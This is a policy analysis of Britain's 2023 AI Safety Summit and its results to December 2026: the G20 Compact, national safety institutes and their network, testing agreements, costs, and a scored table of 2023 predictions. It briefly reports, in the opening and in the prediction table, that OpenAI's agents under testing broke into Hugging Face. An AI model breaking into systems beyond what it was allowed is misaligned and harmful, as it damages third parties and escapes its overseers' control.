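In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a law covering every stage of AI from development to use, and for a single AI regulator that could enforce it (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). The government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators, much as the 2023 white paper had. A parliamentarian also asked, in a letter published by the UK Parliament, whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

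There is a reasonable case for starting abroad. Most of the leading developers are American, and Narayan pointed out that anyone can obtain increasingly capable open models, so a British law alone would leave much of the danger untouched. Companies would also rather follow one set of rules than twenty. But the case is weaker for some of the four guardrails than for others. Britain could require developers who sell there to report incidents, as the EU has done, without waiting for China's consent. It would then be asking other countries to adopt a rule it had already tried. Developers in Britain have had no new legal duties under either Sunak, who wanted to understand the models before legislating, or Burnham, who wants an international agreement first.

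The government has been more generous with money. The Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Only part of this can be for the Institute, and the Prime Minister's Office did not say how much. It said the money came on top of £200 million from the last spending review. The Institute received £240 million in the 2025 review, so the £200 million may describe a different programme. The £500 million is separate from the similar sum set aside for the Sovereign AI Unit.

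### Getting the G20 to agree

The G20 works by consensus, so any member can block a text. Fifteen of its 19 countries agreed the Declaration, which gives Burnham a start, but Argentina, Mexico, Russia and South Africa did not. Russia is the most awkward of the four. Sunak could agree the Declaration without Russia, which took no part at Bletchley, but Burnham needs its consent.

The United States has also damaged the G20. It boycotted the 2025 summit in South Africa, and Rogers (2026), in *Britain’s chairing of the G20 should start with the Commonwealth*, argues that Burnham may have to rescue agreement by consensus. Trump then left South Africa out of the Miami summit, which opens on 14 December at his golf resort. No host had excluded a member from a leaders' meeting before, according to Bociurkiw (2026), in *The World Order Is Running on Empty*. Burnham will have to decide whether to invite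 South Africa back, possibly starting a quarrel with Trump before talks on AI have made progress.

The last G20 summit Britain hosted, in 2009, is a more encouraging precedent. Leaders there pledged an extra $1.1 trillion to help the world economy through the financial crisis. But that crisis had already hurt most of the countries present, whereas Burnham is asking governments to act against a danger that his own experts call highly uncertain. Some of those governments also think they are winning the race to build the AI that could pose it.

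In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and he has called warnings about threats to humanity's survival a "HOAX". But his officials now ask companies for incident reports and have opened a dialogue on AI with China. Burnham may do better to present the Compact as a way to spread rules that American companies already follow than as a limit on those companies.

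China is likely to accept the principle of human control easily, because its minister argued for it at Bletchley. Allowing foreign experts to check Chinese developers would be much harder. China also has its own forum, the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. On 17 July Xi Jinping said it would work with African, Latin American and Southeast Asian countries, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). If Xi can gather many of the same countries there on terms he prefers, he has less need of a Manchester agreement.

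Chatham House argued in December that Britain could lead on preventing loss of control of AI through the G20, but only if both the United States and China took part. When G20 finance ministers met in North Carolina this autumn, the American hosts issued a chair's statement on trade claiming that every participant except China agreed with them, according to Global Times' *Why have the US' proposals stalled at the G20?* (2026). The Chinese state newspaper quoted an expert who said the United States was exaggerating this unity. Burnham could publish a similar statement on AI if the talks failed, but without China it would add little to the testing statement of 2023.

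He could also start with a smaller group of countries. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reported in October that other middle powers increasingly saw the need to cooperate, and urged Britain to help them do so. Such a group could agree sooner and share the cost of testing, though nearly all the models that concerned its members would come from countries outside the group.

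Time may be the hardest problem. Sunak's team prepared the Bletchley summit in about ten weeks. The Manchester summit is almost a year away, though Burnham told MPs that the world could not wait until then to act. As of 5 December 2026 the Compact consists of four principles, and other governments will get their first chance in Miami to respond to the Institute's proposed standards.

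## What other governments copied and what Britain received

Andy Burnham is asking the G20 for new promises on AI safety. Several of its members have already copied the government team that Britain set up in 2023 to test AI models.

### Institutes abroad

By October 2024, less than a year after the summit, seven jurisdictions had an AI safety institute or something like it. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, note that people usually credit Britain with the idea. They put the British, American and Japanese institutes in a first wave, "heavily influenced" by the British work that led up to Bletchley. All three are technical teams inside government that concentrate on advanced AI and spend most of their effort on evaluations. The United States and Japan also copied the British institute's main weakness, its lack of regulatory powers.

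The other four resemble the British model less closely. Singapore gave the job to an existing research centre that had received its start-up money in 2022. Canada set aside C$50 million but had published little about its plans. France gave innovation as much attention as safety. The EU's AI Office has a safety unit that does similar work, but the office is also a regulator for the whole European market. The EU had begun designing such a body in 2021, so Britain can claim little credit for it.

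Germany followed much later, when its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to found an institute. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes it as drawing inspiration from the British one. The decision also carries out a commitment Germany made at the Seoul summit. The institute began as a "virtual" body that relies on the cybersecurity agency and the telecoms and energy regulator, and by early August it was in contact with its British and French counterparts. Pralle and colleagues discuss turning it into a state-owned company, partly to give it more freedom over pay, which has also been a problem for the British Institute.

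The German institute will not regulate anyone either. Interest groups there argued that developers would trust it more if it stayed separate from the regulators, much as the British Institute argues. But Germany has less need for its institute to regulate, because the EU's AI Office can enforce rules on the companies the institute studies, while Britain has no such enforcer.

At least ten other countries have now set up similar organisations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also give the number as ten, and write that Britain often helped. Their figure seems to come from the launch of an international network whose ten members included Britain itself and the EU, so only eight were other countries. China and Germany have founded institutes since then.

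### The network of institutes

More than twenty countries at the Seoul summit in May 2024 endorsed the role of safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced plans there to link the institutes in a network, the US Department of Commerce reported. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In their mission statement, which the Government of Canada published as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the members said they hoped to begin "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety".

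In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the name. The centre still tests whether models can help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. But it must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

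That December the members met in San Diego and renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a change MLex reported in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). Britain, which had dropped "safety" from its own Institute's name ten months earlier, became the network's coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said the new name reflected a new focus on the science of testing. This purpose is narrower than reducing harm, but it describes fairly well what the members can do together, since the network has no authority over any developer.

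In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on good practice, as Liz Kendall had promised in April. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance is for independent testers and covers how to choose what to measure, get a model to perform at its best, keep useful logs and make results comparable. The members plan to work next on testing AI agents.

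*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) is much more critical, arguing that the network has weakened since the United States withdrew from joint testing and that its coordination is "increasingly nominal". That slightly overstates the decline, since the United States was still a member in July and the network's guidance builds on an American government document. But countries can share methods far more easily than access to models. Two months after the Seoul meeting, the White House was asking American companies to withhold their new models from the network's coordinator until American officials had tested them.

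### Agreements with individual countries

Britain has also signed agreements with single governments. The main ones on testing are these:

| Partner | Date | What the two sides plan to do | Most definite item |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | April 2024 | Develop a shared approach to evaluation, do research together, share information and explore staff exchanges | At least one joint test of a publicly available model |
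| Canada | May 2024, renewed October 2026 | Share information, work on technical standards and explore joint evaluations | Regular exchanges on what frontier models can do |
| Australia | May 2026 | Share information and testing methods, and do research together | Support for the international network |
| Norway | November 2026 | Explore cooperation on testing, computing and defence | Regular contact between ministers |

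Most of the verbs in these agreements are as noncommittal as those in the Declaration. In the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), a summary of the agreement with the United States, the two institutes "intend" to do everything listed. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also states that it creates no legal rights or obligations.

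The agreement between the British and American institutes was a weak promise, but both sides wanted to work together. They went further than one test of a public model, and in late 2024 they jointly tested Anthropic and OpenAI models before release. But the agreement covered cooperation between the two institutes, not Britain's access to American companies' models, so Britain could not use it to object when the White House stepped in two years later.

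The Canadian agreement has become more substantial. When the two governments renewed it on 13 October 2026, they agreed to pass sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes Australia, New Zealand and the United States, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Trusted channels matter because the most useful test results are often too dangerous to publish.

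For now, Britain probably gives Australia more than it gets in return. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) described Australia's institute as still being set up. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* stressed hacking and mentioned possible staff exchanges, which would help a new team learn quickly. Australia and Canada had already signed their own agreement that March, published as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026). The institutes are therefore starting to work together without going through Britain, which is a good sign for the idea of national institutes even if it makes Britain less central.

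### The later summits and the cost of the first

The summits have continued, but their focus has shifted away from frontier AI. Seoul kept both that focus and Britain's smaller meeting for leaders. Paris, which France and India co-chaired in February 2025, brought together nearly a hundred countries, according to techUK's *AI Safety*, and covered far more subjects. Delhi concentrated on development a year later. The next summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the Swiss minister Albert Rösti wants it to help developing countries take part in AI, La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported. British ministers have changed their language too. Britain refused to sign the Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but a year later, in a foreword to the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, Kanishka Narayan hoped the Delhi summit would shape AI for "inclusive growth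 and a sustainable future".

Bletchley cost the technology department £27.7 million in the 2023–24 financial year, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cost of the AI Safety Summit* (2024), an answer to a freedom of information request. That is about £185,000 for each of the roughly 150 attendees, though it presumably includes months of preparation. The full cost to the government was probably higher, since the figure covers only one department. The Swiss government plans to spend nearly 6 million francs on organising the Geneva summit, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). That is roughly a fifth of the British figure, but it is a budget rather than a final bill and may leave out different costs.

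Britain and its partners pledged £80 million for AI work in Africa through the AI for Development collaboration, so only part of that sum is a cost to Britain. The figure does not show what they have since paid for, and the value of the funding depends on what the projects achieve.

### Investment, jobs and a testing industry

Sunak had said that leading on AI safety would bring jobs and investment to Britain. OpenAI announced its first office outside the United States, in London, on 28 June 2023, about three weeks after Sunak announced the summit. A company rarely chooses its first foreign office that quickly, so the summit probably did not bring OpenAI to London, though the government's interest in AI may have helped.

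British AI companies later attracted a record £2.9 billion in a single year, with an average deal of £5.9 million, according to the UK government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*. But the Stanford figures that Bloomberg quoted during the summit put British AI investment in 2022 higher, at $4.4 billion, or about £3.5 billion at that year's exchange rate. The two counts must define an AI company or an investment differently, so comparing them can't show whether investment rose after Bletchley.

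Other events have attracted much larger sums. At Labour's International Investment Summit in October 2024, companies committed more than £24 billion to AI projects, much of it for data centres, according to a UK Parliament transcript. The minister giving evidence said planning reforms had made these centres easier to build. Those reforms explain the investment more convincingly than Bletchley does, because land, electricity and planning permission matter far more to a company choosing a data centre site than a declaration on frontier risks.

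The case is stronger for recruitment. Without the taskforce and the Institute, the government would probably have hired very few of the experts who now test models for it. But some of them came from laboratories with offices in London, so hiring them helped the government more than it increased the country's supply of researchers.

The largest claim is about AI assurance, the business of checking whether AI systems work as they should and are safe to use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit 12,500 jobs and £1 billion a year to an "organic ecosystem" around the Institute and the summit, but those figures are for the whole British assurance sector. It includes firms that check ordinary software for bias or compliance with data protection law, subjects that Sunak deliberately left off the summit's agenda.

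The timing doesn't fit either. The government published the figures in November 2024, a year after the summit, which is too soon for an industry of 12,500 people to have appeared. The research centre GovAI, one of three organisations that Cavanaugh and Camilleri name as examples, was advising on what the summit should achieve before it took place. Apollo Research, another of the three, fits their argument better because it tests frontier models for dangerous behaviour, which is close to the Institute's own work.

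The summit would look like good value if it were responsible for even 3 per cent of the sector's £1 billion for a single year, since that £30 million would exceed the department's £27.7 million bill. Nobody has shown that it contributed even this much. The Treasury also would not get the whole £1 billion back, because that figure measures what the firms add to the economy, not what they pay in tax.

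Cavanaugh and Camilleri also quote a government forecast that the sector could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right policies, and mention an £11 million fund for new assurance technology. If the industry grows that fast, the Institute's free software and trained staff may be part of the reason.

### How much the summit caused

Credit for the American institute is hard to assign, but the summit probably affected the date of the announcement and the closeness of the partnership with Britain more than the decision to create the institute. Raimondo announced it at Bletchley and promised a formal partnership with the British one, according to Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute*. But British officials said they had known about the plan for months. The Biden administration also put the new body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal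 agency, and asked it to put into practice NIST's existing framework for managing AI risks, as the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) explained.

Araujo and colleagues write that Britain heavily influenced the early institutes, but that explaining why such bodies emerged is beyond the scope of their paper.

Dated government papers would be better evidence. Britain could claim little credit for the American institute if officials there had drafted a plan before June 2023, when Sunak announced his summit, but a good deal if the first draft followed a conversation with the British. Germany is the clearest case of British influence so far, because its decision can be traced to a commitment made at the second summit in the series Britain started.

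Comparing countries gives only limited evidence of whether the summit led governments to found AI institutes. All ten founding members of the network attended, but so did 19 other countries, including Germany, which took more than two and a half years to decide on an institute. Britain also tended to invite countries that already mattered in AI, which were the most likely to found institutes anyway. A fairer test would compare guests with similar countries that Britain didn't invite, such as Norway, but there are few of them.

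The summit's effect on Britain is hard to isolate, mainly because DeepMind had already spent years attracting AI researchers to London. ChatGPT also set off a worldwide rush of investment in AI. To separate the summit's effect from these, an economist would need to know whether Britain's share of European AI investment rose after November 2023, and whether it rose more than France's or Germany's. For the testing industry, it would help to know when each firm began, how much of its income comes from frontier models, and whether its founders or customers came through the Institute. Surveying the Institute's recruits could also show what jobs they would otherwise have taken, and in which country.

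### Sunak's work for AI companies

In September 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Business Appointment Application* (2025) set the conditions on which Sunak could become a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. He also took an advisory job at Microsoft. Both companies had attended the Bletchley summit and joined its statement on testing.

Sunak told the committee, which vetted the jobs of former ministers, that he would advise Anthropic's leaders on economic and geopolitical trends and would have no contact with the British government. He said he would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife had set up. For two years after leaving office, until July 2026, he could not lobby or approach the government for Anthropic or advise on government contracts. The ban on using privileged information from his time in office has no end date. As an MP,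 he was also subject to Parliament's ban on paid lobbying.

The committee called Sunak the "driving force" behind the summit and wrote that some of his policies could be seen as benefiting a company such as Anthropic. It also thought people might reasonably worry that the job gave the company unfair influence at a time of intense lobbying over AI rules. But he had met Anthropic only once outside large events, at the Downing Street meeting of May 2023, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about the company. Anthropic approached him after he had stepped down as leader of the opposition. The committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward for what he did as prime minister.

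Defenders can rely on that conclusion, because the committee found no favour given in return for a job. Critics of the companies' influence have a worry that does not depend on a bargain. Sunak listened to the executives' warnings, kept their promises voluntary and later went to work for two of the companies. Other ministers may notice such jobs while they are still deciding whether to regulate the firms that offer them. A two-year limit on lobbying does little to prevent this, and neither does donating the pay to charity, since the next minister may keep it.

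## Expectations of 2023 checked against outcomes

In the autumn of 2023, ministers, academics, campaigners and think tanks wrote down their hopes or fears for the summit. Three years later, most of these statements can be checked. They are a useful test because nobody making them knew that Donald Trump would return to office or that the White House would interfere with the Institute's access to American models.

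### The scoring rule

Each expectation below has one of four verdicts, as things stood on 5 December 2026:

- **Met:** what the person expected had happened, in the ordinary meaning of their words.
- **Partly met:** it had happened for only some of the countries or companies involved, or only for some of the time.
- **Not met:** it had not happened, and no government was working on anything that would bring it about.
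- **Too early to say:** the person gave no deadline, and governments were working on something that could still bring it about.

Pessimistic predictions follow the same rule, so "met" means that the bad outcome happened. A hope counts as met if what was hoped for happened, even if the summit had little to do with it.

Some predictions are too vague to check. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023), Keegan McBride wrote that the Declaration was "unlikely to amount to much". He may well have been right, but people who disagree about the summit will also disagree about what the Declaration would have had to achieve to prove him wrong.

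Whether an expectation counts as met can depend on how strictly it is judged. In the summer of 2023, GovAI listed six useful things that the summit might produce, including commitments from companies and the beginnings of new international institutions. Lennart Heim, one of the list's two authors, reviewed it just after the summit, in comments quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On the UK Summit*. He judged that five of the six had been achieved and that the other, the spread of British AI policy, was still open. He counted the British and American institutes as the beginnings of international institutions, though both were national bodies.

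On the forecasting website Metaculus, 43 people predicted whether leading institutions at the summit would make "concrete and meaningful commitments to advance AI safety". The question, *Will top institutions participating in the UK's global AI Safety Summit*, was settled as "no". Whoever settled it evidently required more than Heim, who had asked whether promises existed.

### Twelve expectations

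On 4 September 2023, the British government said the summit would agree "practical next steps" and a roadmap for the longer term. As the summit ended, Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's taskforce, announced four "wins". One was that governments, not only companies, would now test the next models.

Others expected less. According to UKTN's *Government lays out AI Safety Summit objectives*, the Labour MP Darren Jones thought ministers might identify the main risks but would probably not agree on concrete ways to address them. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023), published six days before the summit, ruled out a new regulatory framework as an outcome but said Britain could start a process that led to one.

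Civil society groups were mostly worried about the companies' influence. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the UK AI Safety Summit*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he wanted governments to get detailed promises from industry and publish "roadmaps to regulation". The institute also signed a joint statement by some of the few groups that ministers had invited. That statement, CDT's *Civil Society Communique* (2023), warned against treating a small part of the industry as the main experts on AI.

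Cuéllar (2023), then president of the Carnegie Endowment, gave the warmest verdict. A week after the summit, he called it "a major diplomatic breakthrough" in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*.

| Expectation | Source and date | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summit would produce "a roadmap for longer-term action" | UK government, 4 September 2023 | Governments agreed no roadmap, and each host has chosen its own agenda | Not met |
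| Governments would probably not agree anything solid on what to do about the risks | Darren Jones, in UKTN, September 2023 | The Declaration sets no specific duties, but ten countries and the EU agreed a plan for testing | Partly met |
| The summit would not create an international regulatory framework | Chatham House, 26 October 2023 | It created none | Met |
| Summits in South Korea and France would return to tougher policies on AI safety | UK government, 2 November 2023 | Seoul kept to the subject, but Paris moved on to others | Partly met |
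| Leading companies would let governments test their next models | Ian Hogarth, in Mowshowitz, November 2023 | Anthropic and OpenAI largely did, with gaps in 2024 and 2026 | Partly met |
| Inviting China had created "a continuing forum" for discussing these risks | Robert Trager, University of Oxford, 3 November 2023 | China still takes part in the summits, but they deal less with safety | Partly met |
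| The G7 and the United States had undercut Britain's attempt to lead on AI safety | Keegan McBride, University of Oxford, 3 November 2023 | Trump revoked the American order, and other countries copied the Institute | Not met |
| Compulsory government approval would keep new firms out of the market | Felipe Thomaz, University of Oxford, 3 November 2023 | Britain requires no approval, and makers of open-weight models are only months behind the leaders in hacking skills | Not met |
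| The summit might lead to a binding international agreement | Carissa Véliz, University of Oxford, 3 November 2023 | It has not, but Britain wants a G20 agreement in November 2027 | Too early to say |
| Technology companies would gain power, and regulation would be "not fit for purpose" | Civil society groups, in CDT, November 2023 | Five companies control 70 per cent of AI computing power, but Britain has no new AI law to judge | Partly met |
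| Countries would build a global network of institutes | Cuéllar, 9 November 2023 | Ten members launched one in November 2024 | Met |
| Between 2025 and 2030, new systems could start to behave in ways that people struggle to control | Unnamed company delegate, in Cuéllar, 9 November 2023 | Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in summer 2026 | Met |

The last forecast is the most impressive because the delegate gave a time frame and the incident happened less than two years into it. But Cuéllar does not name the delegate, so nobody can check that person's other predictions.

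McBride was right that Britain would not set the rules for AI, but neither of the rivals he named set them. Biden's order did not last. In December 2023, RyanBeck (2023), in *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies*, asked Metaculus users how many of the seven companies with published safety policies would say before 2025 that they intended to follow the G7's code of conduct. Only one did. Others may have joined later, so this shows only that the code started slowly.

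Thomaz, who teaches marketing at Oxford, thought the largest companies had lobbied successfully for rules that would shut out small competitors. He believed the American order and Sunak's plans required government approval before releasing a model, but neither did. In 2026 the White House began to influence who could use the newest models, but those controls have so far mostly restricted Anthropic and OpenAI, the kind of companies Thomaz expected to benefit.

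Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, also described what failure would look like: "a few nice photos, a toothless and vague declaration, and well wishes". Much of that fits the Declaration fairly well, but the summit also produced the Institute and the scientific report. The verdict on her hope for a binding agreement is generous. Burnham has not said that the Manchester Compact would be binding, and even a non-binding one will be hard to get.

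### The tougher policies left for later

In the chair's summary, the UK government listed eight subjects that participants wanted to revisit at later summits. Action on three of them would have changed the most for developers.

The first expectation was to put voluntary commitments on a legal footing "in due course", alongside common safety standards that scientists could measure. In *Our work related to the UK AI Safety Summit*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, had also hoped the summit would start to move the discussion towards enforcement. The EU has put such commitments on a legal footing for the developers of large models. The United States did so in part, through an order it later revoked. Britain has not done so. The verdict is therefore "partly met" across the governments at Bletchley but "not met" for Britain.

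The second proposal was for governments to make developers prove that a model is safe before releasing it. At present testers have to find a danger, so a model may pass only because it was tested poorly. Participants suggested applying the requirement either to the current generation of models or only to those above a certain level of capability. Britain, the EU and the United States have not adopted it.

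The proposal that developers prove a model safe before releasing it faced a good practical objection in 2023, because British officials doubted that any test could certify safety. That doubt is also the best argument for the proposal. In November 2026 the Institute's directors told Burnham that they had no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would work on much more capable systems. If developers had to prove safety first, they could not release such systems until somebody found better techniques. The present rules let them release such systems despite the uncertainty.

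The third was government testing during a model's training, along with new ways to predict, before training starts, what a model will be able to do. Trager, who directs an Oxford research centre on AI governance, thought it a specific achievement of the second day that participants recognised the need to monitor development as well as release. Monitoring development has since become more important because AI companies now use their own models to write code and run experiments, and can do so long before releasing those models to customers. The Institute usually sees a model only shortly before release.

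The other five subjects were less demanding or less definite:

- standards for how often a system may "fail or surprise"
- tests of AI systems in the places where people use them, with an "infallible off-switch" for those that run critical infrastructure
- the risks and benefits of open-source models
- interference in elections
- a fair distribution of AI's benefits

Later hosts, particularly India, have done most about the last of these. Burnham's guardrail on human control is close to the off-switch, but it is still only a proposal. Governments have not agreed what to do about open models, which is more urgent now that those models are only months behind the best closed ones at hacking.

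### Whether the summits kept their subject

Hogarth celebrated the agreement to hold two more summits, saying Britain had "created a new international process to make the world safer". Whether he was right depends on the measure used.

The meetings continued, which is the easiest outcome to check. *After the Summit* (2023), from the University of Southampton, expected the next two in March and November 2024. They took place in May 2024 and February 2025, a minor delay. Delhi hosted another in 2026, and Geneva is next. The number of countries also rose from 28 at Bletchley to nearly a hundred in Paris. By this measure, Hogarth's expectation was met.

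On the stricter test of whether the dangers of frontier AI remained the main subject, the expectation is not met. They did in Seoul, but no later host has put them first. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the Royal United Services Institute, found that the Paris summit had "pivoted to boosterism", meaning that it promoted AI instead of facing its risks. Switzerland wants its summit to concentrate on human-centred, trustworthy and inclusive AI, and will hold it with the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, according to *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026). When the Swiss minister Albert Rösti spoke about AI's threats in July 2026, he named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions, La Télé reported. These are closer to the harms that Sunak left to other forums.

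*The Future of the AI Summit Series*, published by Trager's research centre, credits the series with the Declaration, the scientific report and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of promises companies made in Seoul. All three began at the first two summits. The paper calls the series an "improvised sequence" and argues that it now needs a more formal structure. This suggests the process worked well for about seven months, so "partly met" seems fair.

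A fourth test is whether governments kept working on the subject anywhere, even outside the summits. They did, through the network of institutes, the UN's scientific panel and now Burnham's plans for the G20. Hogarth's expectation holds up well on this test, but only because governments did elsewhere what he expected them to do at the summits.

The second test is the fairest for his claim, because he was talking about the summits and about safety. The related expectation in the table is rated slightly higher, as "partly met", because the British government had named only the Korean and French summits, and the Korean one did keep to safety. The date of checking also matters, since both expectations seemed on course in June 2024 but looked much worse by February 2025.

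GovAI researchers Garfinkel, Anderljung and colleagues foresaw part of the problem in *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit*, written before Seoul. They thought the series would "likely run for many years" but could also "sputter out". They feared that governments would lose sight of its purpose, send more junior people and make weaker promises. They advised the Korean hosts to start work on a long-term roadmap, which British ministers had said the first summit would include. Governments stayed interested in the summits and more of them came, but they wanted to talk about other things.

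### Who judged best

Chatham House has the best record, mainly because it claimed little. Besides ruling out a new framework, it named signs of success that were easy to check, such as another AI power agreeing to host the next summit. It also asked whether there could be a "London effect". Companies often follow EU standards everywhere so that they can sell in the EU's huge market. Britain had no market of that size, so Chatham House thought it would have to rely on bringing people together and setting an example. Institutes modelled on the British one have since spread, roughly as it described.

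People close to the summit correctly predicted what Britain could build with its own money and staff, but were less reliable about anything that needed companies or other governments. Cuéllar foresaw the network and thought Bengio's group could be the first step towards a permanent scientific body, which the UN has since created. But he wrote that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia had signed the commitment on testing before release, and the UK government names none of them in the testing statement. His colleagues at Carnegie had helped with the summit and argued for such a commitment, so he may have been too ready to believe that everyone had accepted it.

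The academic critics saw that the Declaration required little and that Britain was in no hurry to regulate, but several underestimated the Institute or barely mentioned it. None of the people in the table predicted what went wrong in September 2026. Sceptics had worried that companies would break their promises, but hardly anyone had considered that the American government might ask companies to break them.

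These judgements depend heavily on which statements are in the table. Four of the twelve come from one set of comments Oxford academics made on a single day, and all twelve were published in English. Precise predictions are also easier to score than vague ones, which favours people who write carefully. The table includes the forecast from Cuéllar's unnamed delegate partly because it came true, and many wrong guesses from the same week have probably been forgotten.

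Six of the twelve expectations are hopes or favourable claims, and six are warnings or low expectations. Among the hopes, one is met and one is not. Among the warnings, two are met and two are not. Neither side has the better record, but small changes to the selection would alter that. If the table left out Thomaz and replaced McBride's remark about Britain's rivals with his remark about the Declaration, the pessimists would have no clear failures. They would have three if the table added to the original twelve the fear that Britain and China would never agree on a text, which Sunak attributed to his critics.
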